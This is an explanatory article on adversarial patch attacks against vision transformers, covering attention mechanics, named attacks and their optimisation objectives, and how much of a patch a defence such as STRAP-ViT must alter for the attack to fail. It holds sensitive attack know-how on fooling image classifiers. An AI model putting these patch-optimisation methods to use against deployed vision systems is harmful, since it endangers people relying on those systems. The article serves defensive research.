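# How well adversarial patch attacks on vision transformers survive partial alteration of the patch

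## What is an adversarial patch on a vision transformer, and what does altering part of it mean?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised so that a computer vision model gets the whole image wrong. In the best-known example, from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), a printed sticker placed on a table beside a banana made an image classifier report a toaster. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that builds up its output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers (ViTs), which came later, let every part of the image exchange information with every other part in every layer. Attackers have since adapted adversarial patches to ViTs.

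A patch does not always reach the model intact. A defender may blank or blur a suspicious region, and a printed patch may be half hidden behind a lamp post or slightly out of place in the photograph. Whether the attack still works depends partly on how the model divides up the image and what the attacker optimised the patch to do. It also depends, more than one might expect, on how the experimenter measures success.

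### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can classify images if it receives them as a sequence of small squares. The usual configuration divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each square holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). The model multiplies this list of numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector, called a token, which represents the square in all later steps.

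*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the remaining steps. The model adds to each token a code for its position in the grid. It also adds an extra vector to the sequence, called the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. The sequence then passes through a stack of identical blocks, each of which applies self-attention followed by a small neural network that processes every token separately.

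Self-attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by taking dot products, turns the resulting scores into weights, and replaces the token's content with the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

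Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the dimension of each key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that the weights for each query sum to one, which means one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Because of the exponential, a key whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times as much weight. Each layer of a ViT runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices.

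The class token takes part in all of this and gathers information about the image from layer to layer. After the last block, the model predicts the label from the class token alone. An attacker who controls a single square therefore has to influence the class token, either directly or through the other tokens.

Two relatives of the standard ViT, DeiT and the Swin Transformer, come up often. DeiT has nearly the same architecture but is trained differently. Swin restricts attention to local windows and shifts them between layers, so a token cannot attend to the whole image in a single layer.

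### The attacker and the objective

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, write the attacked image in a form that nearly all patch attacks share:

$$\hat{x}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

The mask m equals one inside the chosen region and zero outside it, δ holds the attacker's pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch replaces the original pixels in that region. Older adversarial attacks changed every pixel of the image by an amount too small to see. A patch attack changes only one region but doesn't limit the size of the change, so each pixel there can take any valid value. Some attackers restore a limit to disguise the patch, as Brown and colleagues did when they made one resemble a tie-dye pattern.

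Most studies assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how each patch pixel affects the output. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker a single patch, which need not be inconspicuous, at a fixed position. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a more practical attacker, whose patch covers no more than about 5% of the image, can be printed, and works across different images and models. Patch sizes also vary widely. On a 224-pixel image, a patch the size of one square covers 0.5% of the area, a 40-pixel patch covers 3.2%, and the 84-pixel patch that Dutta and Zhang use covers 14%.

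To find the patch, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Brown and colleagues state it in its general form:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat{y}\mid A(p,t,x,l)\big)\Big]$$

The operator A takes the patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes the result onto image x at location l. The attacker samples images, transformations and locations at random, computes the model's probability for the target label ŷ, and uses gradients to adjust the patch's pixels to raise that probability. After many such steps, the patch works on average across the sampled images, transformations and locations.

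Averaging over t and l is what "training over transformations" means. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains that it is needed because ordinary adversarial noise stops working when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. Brown and colleagues averaged over rotations, scales and positions, but not over patches with pieces missing. The standard objective therefore doesn't train a patch to tolerate partial cover, although an attacker could add partial cover to the list of transformations.

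Averaging over many images x produces a universal patch, meant to work on any image. If the attacker uses only one image, the same formula produces a per-image patch, usually at a fixed location. An untargeted attack drops the target label ŷ and pushes the model away from the correct label toward any wrong one.

### The attacks by name

Eight attacks recur in tests on ViTs, and several of them date from before ViTs existed.

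Brown and colleagues' Adversarial Patch is universal and targeted, and its loss has no attention term. They attribute its effect to salience, because a classifier trained to give one label per picture learns to pick out the most conspicuous item. G-Patch, from Shao's *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), is also universal and targeted, and its loss also has no attention term. Shao trained a small generator network to turn random noise into the patch, and pasted the patch at random positions during training so that the attack would not need to line up with the token grid.

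RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) comes from Eykholt and colleagues' *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) and consists of black and white stickers on a road sign. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker optimises the stickers over photographs of the sign taken in varied conditions, using a mask to confine them to certain parts of the sign. RP2 falls between per-image and universal attacks because it is specific to an object but not to a photograph, and it does not target attention. Unlike the rest, it uses several separate stickers, a feature that *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) highlights. A defender can therefore cover one sticker completely and leave the others untouched.

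LaVAN, GDPA and IAP produce patches for individual images, and none is designed to capture attention. The algorithm in Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg's *LaVAN* (2018) takes one image, one target label and one location. It adjusts a small square at that location until the model predicts the target label with high confidence or 10,000 steps have passed. GDPA, from Li and Ji's *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021), trains a generator once, then uses it to produce a pattern and a position for each image. Dutta and Zhang's IAP is a targeted attack designed to make the patch invisible. It places the patch where the model is sensitive to changes that people have difficulty seeing, and it changes each pixel's brightness while keeping its base colour.

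Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool are per-image attacks that target attention. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) selects the token that receives the most attention from the other tokens in an early-to-middle layer. It then optimises the pixels of that token's square both to cause a wrong label and to draw still more attention. Attention-Fool, by Lovisotto and colleagues, keeps the patch's position fixed and raises the scores between the queries and the patch's key before the softmax. One variant raises only the score for the class token's query.

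Papers sometimes use these names for different experiments, so a result for "LaVAN" or "RP2" in one paper may not apply to the same name in another. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes LaVAN patches as transferable across arbitrary images and locations, which does not fit the one-image algorithm above. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) uses LaVAN's procedure but drops the target label and aligns the patch exactly with one of the model's squares. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, "RP2" means two to five square patches on an ordinary photograph, with no road sign.

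### Ways of altering part of a patch

The crudest alteration is to blank pixels by overwriting them with black or grey. Many defences instead fill the region with plausible content. Dutta and Zhang list several that locate a suspicious region and then reconstruct it with an autoencoder or a diffusion model, networks that can generate missing image content. Both approaches remove the attacker's pixel values from the treated region.

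Smoothing is a gentler alteration than blanking. The filter in Khanal and colleagues' Filtered-ViT replaces each pixel with the colour that minimises the weighted total distance to the colours around it, using windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and blending the results. Such a filter removes isolated extreme pixels but can leave coarser structure. The share of a patch that is altered therefore doesn't fully describe the alteration, because a patch smoothed all over may retain more of the attack than one with half its area blanked.

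A defender can also alter the tokens, which are the vectors the model makes from the squares. Chattopadhyay and colleagues score each token by how much its statistics differ from those of clean images, and change only the highest-scoring ones. They use a random combination of capping the vector's size, shrinking it with an affine map, and passing it through a softmax. Deleting a token goes further than changing it this way or blanking the pixels. A blanked square still produces a token with a key and a value, and other tokens can still attend to it.

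The number of tokens altered does not determine how much of the patch's area is altered. Suppose a 40-pixel patch has its top left corner on the grid. It then touches nine squares, filling four, half filling another four, and covering a quarter of the last. Altering one of the filled squares changes 256 of the patch's 1,600 pixels, or 16%, while altering the quarter-covered one changes 4%. In other positions, the same patch can touch up to sixteen squares. Altering two tokens can therefore change anything from a sliver of the patch to almost a third of it.

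Shifting the patch can count as an alteration even though it destroys nothing, because it breaks the patch's alignment with the grid of squares. If a patch that exactly fills one square moves one pixel to the right, about 94% of its area stays in that square. But every pixel now has a different position within its square, so the learned matrix multiplies it by different numbers, and the resulting token is no longer the one the attacker optimised. This alignment matters little for a convolutional network, which has no such grid at its input.

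Finally, some alterations change every pixel slightly. Shao adds random noise to finished patches, and also adds a constant to some colour channels, which changes the hue but not the texture. His brightness experiment differs because it narrows the range of values that the generator may output. The attacker can therefore adapt the patch to the restriction while optimising it, which isn't the case when a patch is altered after it is finished.

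The same caution applies to a variant that Fu and colleagues call Sparse Patch-Fool, which limits how many pixels within a square the attacker may change. It measures how few pixels are enough when the attacker chooses them and optimises them jointly, so it does not directly test partial alteration of a finished patch. If a defender restored part of a finished patch to the original image, the remainder would be one of the many candidates that this search covers. Assuming the search works well, the damaged patch could do no better than the search's result, and it could do far worse.

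Certified defences alter the image on a larger scale. One type, described by Khanal and colleagues, keeps only one block or band of the image, discards the rest, and aggregates the predictions over many such views. Some views miss the patch, and others contain a slice of it. The proof treats any view that touches the patch as lost, so it does not depend on how harmful a slice really is.

All of this assumes that someone is deliberately trying to disarm the patch. A defender targets the region that looks most suspicious, and may mistakenly erase part of the real object. Dirt, glare or a passing pedestrian can block any part of the scene, and will often cover an edge of the patch but not its centre. There is no reason to expect deliberate and accidental changes to weaken the attack equally, even when they alter the same share of the patch.

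Studies of "natural" corruption do not fill this gap, because they mostly address a different question. Gu and colleagues apply 15 kinds of ordinary corruption to squares of otherwise clean images to test the model's robustness. Khanal and colleagues treat scanner noise and occlusions in radiographs as interference that their filter should remove. Neither study tests the effect of corrupting an adversarial patch.

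### What one would want to measure

The ideal experiment would take a finished patch, alter a share r of its area, and record how often the attack still succeeds, for r from zero to one. Over N images that the model classifies correctly when clean, with a_r standing for the alteration and f for the model, the quantity is

$$\text{ASR}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a_r(\hat{x}_i))=\hat{y}\big]$$

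where the bracket counts one if the model outputs the target label and zero otherwise. One would draw a separate curve for each attack and patch size. One would also vary which part of the patch goes first, since losing a corner and losing the middle may not be equivalent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that attacks do differ in how much partial modification they tolerate, but they publish no curves of this kind.

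The right-hand end of the curve, r = 1, needs a control. The attack is gone at that point, but so is the part of the picture under the patch, unless the alteration restores it. If a blank square hides a dog's head, the model may misclassify the dog even without an attack. The fair comparison is the same image with the same blank region and no patch beneath it. For a defence that has to find the patch first, clean accuracy also matters. This is the percentage of unattacked images that the model still classifies correctly with the defence on.

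The metric on the vertical axis matters as much. Shao and Dutta and Zhang report a strict attack success rate, which counts only the cases where the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. Gu and colleagues report the fooling rate, which counts any wrong label, and they include only images that both of the models they compare classify correctly when clean. Fu and colleagues say they prefer robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, and Lovisotto and colleagues use it too. If the model classifies every clean test image correctly, robust accuracy is 100 minus the fooling rate. Otherwise, the images it already misclassifies can lower robust accuracy even though the attack did not cause those errors.

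The strict success rate differs most from the other two measures when an attack is partly broken. Suppose a patch is meant to make a model answer "toaster", and we test it on 100 images that the model classifies correctly when clean. With the patch intact, the model classifies 90 images as toasters, 6 as something else that is wrong, and 4 correctly. After a defender covers part of the patch, it classifies 20 as toasters, 50 as something else that is wrong, and 30 correctly. The fall in the success rate from 90% to 20% makes the defence look effective, but robust accuracy has risen only from 4% to 30%, and the model is still wrong on 70 images.

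Causing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error. When Gu and colleagues required their one-square attack on DeiT-small to target a randomly chosen label, its success rate dropped from 61.5% to 24.9%. A real patch that has been partly altered may therefore be too weak to make the model label a banana as a toaster, but still strong enough to stop it from recognizing the banana.

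## How does a small patch take over the prediction, and what is lost when part of it goes?

A patch that fills a single square supplies one of the 196 image tokens. If every token drew equal attention, the patch's token would receive about 0.5% of each query's attention in a layer. An attacker can raise the attention weight on that token, so that the class token and the other tokens take in more of it. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the weights alone and make the token's value vector so extreme that even a small weight does damage. The effect of losing part of the patch depends on which method the attack relies on.

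### Why one token can draw most of the attention

Lovisotto and colleagues explain why a single key from the patch can match nearly all the queries. In trained transformers, the queries often lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, some distance away. From any one key, all the queries then lie in roughly the same direction, so moving that key toward the query cluster raises its dot product with almost every query at once. The softmax then shifts weight to that key from the others.

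They tested the idea on artificial tokens, drawn at random with a mean of μ and a variance of one in every dimension. The query and key matrices multiplied each token by −w and w respectively, which separates the queries from the keys when μ is not zero. The attacker could change one token by at most ε in each dimension, and succeeded if more than 95% of the queries gave that token an attention weight of at least 0.99. The attack needed a smaller ε when w was larger, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when μ was further from zero.

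Trained models seem to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices measures how much a layer can amplify a change in a token. In the first layer of a base-size model, this value is 0.80 before training; after training, it is 61 in ViT-B (the base-size ViT) and 175 in DeiT-B. In the sixth layer, the trained values are much lower, at about 5 and 29.

Amplification matters because a token takes most of the softmax attention only if its score is far above the others. One token among 196 needs a score 5.3 above the rest to receive half the attention, and 9.9 above to receive 99% of it.

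### Why ordinary attacks mostly work through the values

The output of an attention head is a product of weights and values, so the gradient that an attacker follows has two parts:

$$\nabla_X\,\text{SelfAH}_h(X)=\big[(\nabla_X A_h(X))\,X+A_h(X)\,\mathbf{1}_X\big]\,W_V^h$$

Here X contains the tokens, A_h(X) is the matrix of attention weights for head h, W_V^h is the matrix that produces the values, and 1_X is a matrix of ones. The first term is the effect of changing the attention weights, and the second is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two terms in the first six layers of several ViTs and DeiTs and found that the first was typically about 20 times smaller.

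The softmax causes this imbalance. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is close to zero whenever the weight is close to zero or one. A token with 0.5% of the attention has a derivative of about 0.005. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore very small even when a large rise in the score would help the attack, so the optimiser mostly adjusts the values.

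Attention-Fool avoids the problem by rewarding the attacker for the score itself, before the softmax. For head h in layer l, the extra loss is

$$L_{kq}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B^{hl}_{j i^{*}}$$

where n is the number of queries and B is the scaled dot product between query j and the patch's key, i*. The attacker maximises this average together with the ordinary loss, which measures how little probability the model gives the correct label. Since nobody knows in advance which heads are easiest to fool, the method combines all heads and layers through a smooth maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials). This favours a large success in a few heads over a small one everywhere. The method also rescales the queries and keys so that scores from different heads are comparable.

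Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool, by contrast, rewards the attention weights after the softmax, which leaves it exposed to the small gradients.

### What the attention loss adds

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with a 16-by-16-pixel patch that filled the top left square. They ran an untargeted attack for 250 steps, then repeated it with momentum, so that each step also followed a running average of earlier gradients. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, using the variant of the attention loss that counts only the class token's query. "T" stands for tiny and "B" for base. Models marked 384 take images of 384 by 384 pixels, of which the patch covers 0.17%.

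| Model | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention loss | Ordinary loss, momentum | With attention loss, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
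| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |

The attention loss clearly strengthens the attack on ViT-B, but momentum alone strengthens it almost as much, lowering robust accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%. On the two DeiT-B models, the attention loss adds little. An ordinary attack with a good optimiser is therefore strong, and low robust accuracy is not evidence that a patch works by capturing attention. The corner position also makes ResNet50 look more robust, since its robust accuracy fell to 31.1% when the patch was in the centre.

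The same attack with smaller patches gives an idea of how much of a square the attacker needs. These figures are again robust accuracies in percent, for patches that start at the image's top left corner:

| Patch side | Share of the square | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 100% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 14 pixels | 77% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 24.2 |
| 12 pixels | 56% | 0.0 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 39.2 |
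| 10 pixels | 39% | 5.9 | 22.3 | 38.0 | 52.8 |
| 8 pixels | 25% | 34.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 65.3 |

The attacker optimised a new patch at each size rather than cutting down a finished one. The results still set a rough limit on the damage that part of a patch can do, by the same reasoning as for Sparse Patch-Fool. If a defender restored all but the top left quarter of a finished 16-pixel patch, ViT-B should classify at least about half of the images correctly, provided that the 8-pixel search came close to the best possible result.

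DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, provides a more direct test of partial removal. The convolutional layers spread the patch's influence over several tokens, but Lovisotto and colleagues aimed the attention loss at just one of them. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100. DETR with the larger ResNet101 network scored 54.4 on clean images. A 64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, reduced mAP to 31.8 with the ordinary loss and to 2.1 with the attention loss added. Smaller patches did less damage, with mAP at 3.3 for a 56-pixel patch and 9.8 for a 48-pixel patch.

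They then replaced only the targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image. mAP recovered from 2.1 to 48.9 under the 64-pixel attack with the attention loss, but only from 31.8 to 33.4 under the ordinary attack. The attention loss had made the patch far more damaging but also dependent on a single token. A defender would have to know which token to replace, as the experimenters did.

### How much attention does a successful patch hold?

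Gu and colleagues looked for signs that ordinary patches, optimised without any attention loss, also draw attention. They compared DeiT-small with a ResNet50 of similar size that they had trained in the same way. After attacking both, they computed the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which indicates how sensitive the prediction is to that pixel.

With a 16-pixel patch, the largest gradient toward the true class fell inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet50. The patch covers about 0.5% of the image, so the DeiT-small figure is about 16 times chance and the ResNet50 figure is below chance. The patch also contained 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet50. The largest gradient toward the wrong label the model chose fell inside the patch in 9.6% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet50. With a 32-pixel patch,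 these figures were 12.5% and 0.61%.

The two kinds of model differ greatly, but a rate of 8.3% still means that the most sensitive pixel lay outside the patch in more than nine cases out of ten. Gradients are only an indirect measure of attention, so Gu and colleagues also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace how much each square contributes. The maps show attention moving to the patch, but they are examples and don't show how often this happens.

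A patch can succeed without being the most influential part of the image. Dutta and Zhang used GradCAM, another method for finding the regions that drive a prediction, on images attacked with their inconspicuous IAP patches. The most influential point lay outside the patch in more than 70% of attacked images on every model except ResNet-50, where the figure was 53.7%.

Comparisons between architectures are better evidence that attention matters. Gu and colleagues found that Mixer, a model that cuts the image into the same squares but has no attention, was about as hard to fool as ResNet50. They also found that Swin was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and suggest this is because its local windows stop a single patch from affecting the whole image. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of attention.

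In detectors with deformable attention, each token attends to a few sampled positions instead of all the keys. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), this breaks the central assumption of attacks like Attention-Fool. Attackers have worked around this with a source patch that redirects the sampling of nearby tokens toward a second patch, which carries the adversarial content. Covering either patch should disrupt such an attack, since it depends on both.

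Even in a standard ViT, a patch does not seem to act equally in every layer. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that attention-based patches covering 1–3% of the image become active in only a few layers and do little to update attention in the others, and built a detector on this finding. Attention-Fool's results are consistent with this. When Lovisotto and colleagues aimed the attention loss at a single layer of ViT-B, robust accuracy was 0.0% for the first layer, 39.1% for the second and about 1% for each of the last four, so targeting one well-chosen layer can be enough for the attack to succeed. If patches do act through only a few layers, partial damage to a patch matters mainly through its effect in those layers.

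### A toy calculation of what partial damage does

The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from any study. Suppose an image has N tokens, of which m belong to the patch, and each patch token scores D higher than every other token. The softmax then gives the patch as a whole this share of a query's attention:

$$s=\frac{m\,e^{D}}{m\,e^{D}+N-m}$$

With N = 196 and m = 8, the patch measures 64 by 32 pixels and lines up with the grid. Without an attack, its eight tokens would receive 4% of the attention. Blanking four whole tokens, which is half of the patch, would lower their scores to the level of the tokens outside it. Altering half of the pixels in every patch token instead might halve each token's score advantage.

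| Condition of the patch | Strong capture (D = 5) | Weak capture (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Four of eight tokens blanked | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Score advantage halved in all eight | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The first prediction is that a patch that draws most of the attention can survive the loss of whole tokens. Blanking half of its tokens reduces the patch's share of attention by about an eighth when D is 5, but by almost half when D is 2. At D = 5, the patch tokens together receive more than six times as much attention as the rest of the image, and halving that ratio still leaves them with more than three times as much.

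The second prediction is that damage spread over all the tokens does more harm than the same amount concentrated in a few. Blanking tokens reduces m, which has a proportional effect, while altering every token reduces D, which is in the exponent. At D = 5, a defender would have to blank seven of the eight tokens, or 88% of the patch, to bring the patch's share of attention below one half. Reducing every token's advantage by 37% would have the same effect. Concentrated damage does more harm when D is below about 1.4, but at that level even an undamaged patch draws no more than about 15% of the attention.

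A patch that fills only one square has a single token, so any partial alteration damages that token. If the token scores 10 above the rest, it holds 99% of the attention, and halving that lead to 5 cuts its share to 43%.

Gu and colleagues tested a change similar to the second kind of damage. They divided all the scores, and therefore D, by a temperature T greater than one before applying the softmax. This made ViTs harder to fool at the temperatures they tried and rarely reduced clean accuracy. But the change affects every token in the image, not just those in the patch. *PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, offers a theoretical argument consistent with this result. It also reports that a ViT was less vulnerable to attack on brain scans where its last-layer attention was spread over more tokens.

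### Where the toy calculation could mislead

The assumption of equal scores matters most. Suppose one of the eight tokens scores 8 above the rest of the image and the other seven score 2 above it. The patch then holds 94% of the attention. Blanking the seven weak tokens leaves the share at 94%, but blanking the strong one reduces it to 21%. The DETR patch shows this kind of dependence, and the first prediction fails for it if the defender happens to cover the right token.

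The calculation also treats every token outside the patch alike. Real ViTs often have attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention even in clean images. If one such token scored 6 above the rest, the three shares for D = 5 would drop from 0.86, 0.76 and 0.34 to 0.67, 0.50 and 0.14. The order would stay the same, but the patch could lose less attention before the attack failed.

Halving the advantage is also only a guess at the effect of altering half the pixels. The step from square to token is linear, so each pixel contributes separately to the token. If those contributions mattered equally, restoring half the pixels would remove about half of the attacker's change. But the model normalises each token before computing its query, key and value, which can partly scale the surviving change back up, so the score may fall by less than half. It could also fall by more than half,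 because the attacker optimised the pixels to work together and the most important ones may be lost. Small losses in an early layer can also grow or fade in later ones.

A patch's effect on the prediction depends on its attention weights multiplied by its values, so capturing attention is not enough to produce a wrong label. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary ViTs, without an attack, some sinks draw most of a head's attention but have values close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the other tokens. Setting those values to exactly zero made little difference to the model's final representations, whereas zeroing the values of other sinks, which were of normal size, changed the representations substantially. A damaged patch could likewise still draw attention after losing the content that pushed the prediction toward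 a wrong label.

Attention-Fool's targeted results suggest that an attacker can't rely on attention alone, even when the patch is intact. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make ViT-B output one particular wrong label, the attack with momentum succeeded on 42.7% of images without the attention loss and 43.6% with it.

Patches that work mainly through their values should respond to damage differently from the ones in the toy calculation. If the attention weights stay fixed, the patch's effect on the class token is a weighted sum of its tokens' values. Blanking half of the tokens removes about half of that effect, and so does halving the change in every token's value. Concentrated and spread damage should therefore weaken the attack about equally. Whether the label changes back then depends on how far the intact patch had pushed the image past the point where the model switches to a wrong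 answer.

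## How much of a patch must be altered before the attack fails?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the most direct answer for ViTs, saying that altering half of the patch is enough to make the attack fail. They report studying patches of many sizes and strengths, and say that altering less than half may be enough for some attacks, but don't specify which. They publish only accuracy with and without their defence, STRAP-ViT, so readers have to work out the share of the patch altered from the patch sizes and the number of tokens changed.

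### How STRAP-ViT chooses and alters tokens

STRAP-ViT acts before the first transformer block, when the patch has not yet influenced any other part of the image. It turns each token into a probability distribution p by applying a softmax to the token's channels. It then compares p with q, the average distribution that clean images produce at the same position in the grid. The token's score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are:

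$$s=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q)}$$

H is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the channels. The score is zero if p and q are identical and about 0.83 if they don't overlap at all. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use it because they found that tokens under a patch have higher entropy than tokens elsewhere.

The paper describes the next step in two ways. In one, the defence alters the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 2, 4 or 8. In the other, it alters every token whose score exceeds a threshold, set so that only a small fraction of clean tokens would exceed it. If that fraction were 1%, about two of the 196 tokens in a clean image would exceed the threshold. The printed algorithm uses the threshold and does not include K, while K is defined in the text as the minimum number of tokens that must change for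 the defence to work. The defence could therefore alter more than K tokens in a given image.

The defence then applies its random mix of capping, shrinking and softmax to each selected token, in random order. The randomness is meant to stop an attacker from training a patch against one fixed operation. In the team's own test, an attacker who knew the defence lowered accuracy by at most 15%.

These operations may not destroy a token completely. Because ViTs normalise each token before attention, an operation that only shrank the token would barely change its effect in the first block. Shrinking would matter more in later blocks, because each block adds its output to the incoming token, and a shrunken token makes up less of the sum. Operations that change the pattern across channels, such as the softmax, disrupt the token from the first block. If some altered tokens keep part of their effect,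 the attacks failed with even less of the patch disabled than the number of altered tokens suggests.

### What the defence achieved

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first without STRAP-ViT and then with it. DINOv2 is a ViT pre-trained without labels, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a trained classifier to it. Caltech-101 contains photographs in 101 object categories.

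| Attack | Patch side (pixels) | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, Caltech-101 | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv2, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5 → 80.1 | 90.4 → 88.6 | 83.8 → 86.0 | 95.0 → 93.5 |
| Adversarial Patch | 40 | 3.6 → 78.8 | 5.3 → 87.6 | 7.2 → 83.9 | 8.1 → 91.3 |
| Adversarial Patch | 45 | 2.9 → 77.9 | 1.8 → 88.1 | 7.5 → 83.2 | 5.6 → 91.4 |
| Adversarial Patch | 50 | 1.2 → 78.3 | 1.3 → 87.5 | 5.0 → 83.8 | 5.5 → 89.6 |
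| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4 → 79.2 | 11.2 → 88.4 | 13.0 → 83.2 | 15.4 → 91.9 |
| LaVAN | 45 | 2.1 → 78.4 | 7.9 → 89.1 | 6.0 → 83.6 | 11.5 → 93.8 |
| LaVAN | 50 | 0.3 → 78.5 | 2.4 → 87.8 | 4.1 → 82.2 | 6.3 → 90.0 |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9 → 77.2 | 28.1 → 88.8 | 37.6 → 81.0 | 30.5 → 91.0 |
| GDPA | 45 | 24.6 → 76.8 | 16.8 → 89.4 | 28.3 → 82.2 | 21.4 → 94.0 |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9 → 76.1 | 4.3 → 89.2 | 18.7 → 80.6 | 8.2 → 93.3 |

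Taken at face value, these results are excellent. On ViT-B/16, every attack that cut ImageNet accuracy to below 32% without the defence left it at 76% or more with the defence on. The remaining gap to clean accuracy is sometimes wider than the 2–3% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim. It is 4.4 points for the largest GDPA patch on ViT-B/16 and 5.4 points for the largest Adversarial Patch on DINOv2 with Caltech-101.

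Some of the figures are hard to accept, though. On clean ImageNet images, the defence raised DINOv2's accuracy by 2.2 points, which is odd for a procedure that removes information. Under a 45-pixel Adversarial Patch, DINOv2's reported top-5 accuracy with the defence (the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the model's five most probable) is 100.3%. A single mistyped digit would not explain this, because the accuracy without the defence (18.5%) and the printed gain (81.8 points) add up to 100.3.

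### How much of each patch could it have altered?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that 2, 4 and 8 tokens are about 1%, 2% and 4% of the total. That fits the usual grid of 196 squares on a 224-pixel image. Two squares hold 512 pixels, so two tokens can account for at most 32% of a 40-pixel patch. The same arithmetic for the other sizes gives these upper limits:

| Patch side (pixels) | Patch area (pixels) | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
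|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 32% | 64% | 96% |
| 45 | 2,025 | 25% | 51% | 92% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 20% | 41% | 82% |

The limits assume that the patch is in the position on the grid that most favours the defence, and that the defence picks the squares containing the most of the patch. If a 40-pixel patch fills only one square completely and overlaps the eight around it, four squares cover at most 52% of it instead of 64%. If the defence picks a corner square or background by mistake, the share is even lower.

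With K at 2, none of the three patch sizes can be half covered. With K at 4, the 50-pixel patch still can't be half covered, and the 45-pixel patch barely can. Only K = 8 allows more than half of the patch to be covered at every size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't state which K they used for the single-patch results above. An example image in their paper with K = 2 is captioned as having at least half of the patch covered, which would require a patch no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

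Three explanations could reconcile the numbers with the claim. The simplest is that altering less than half of a patch was enough, at least for some patches, as the team suggests it might be. The threshold could also have selected more than K tokens. Finally, the patch sizes might refer to a larger image, which the model's preprocessing then shrank. Scaling a 256-pixel image to 224 pixels would shrink a 50-pixel patch to about 44 pixels, and four tokens could then cover up to 53% of it. For two tokens to cover half of a 50-pixel patch, the original image would have to be 350 pixels wide. The paper gives no input size, but a 50-pixel patch covers almost exactly 5% of a 224-pixel image, which is the most that the team's stated threat model allows. This is some evidence that the patches were not shrunk.

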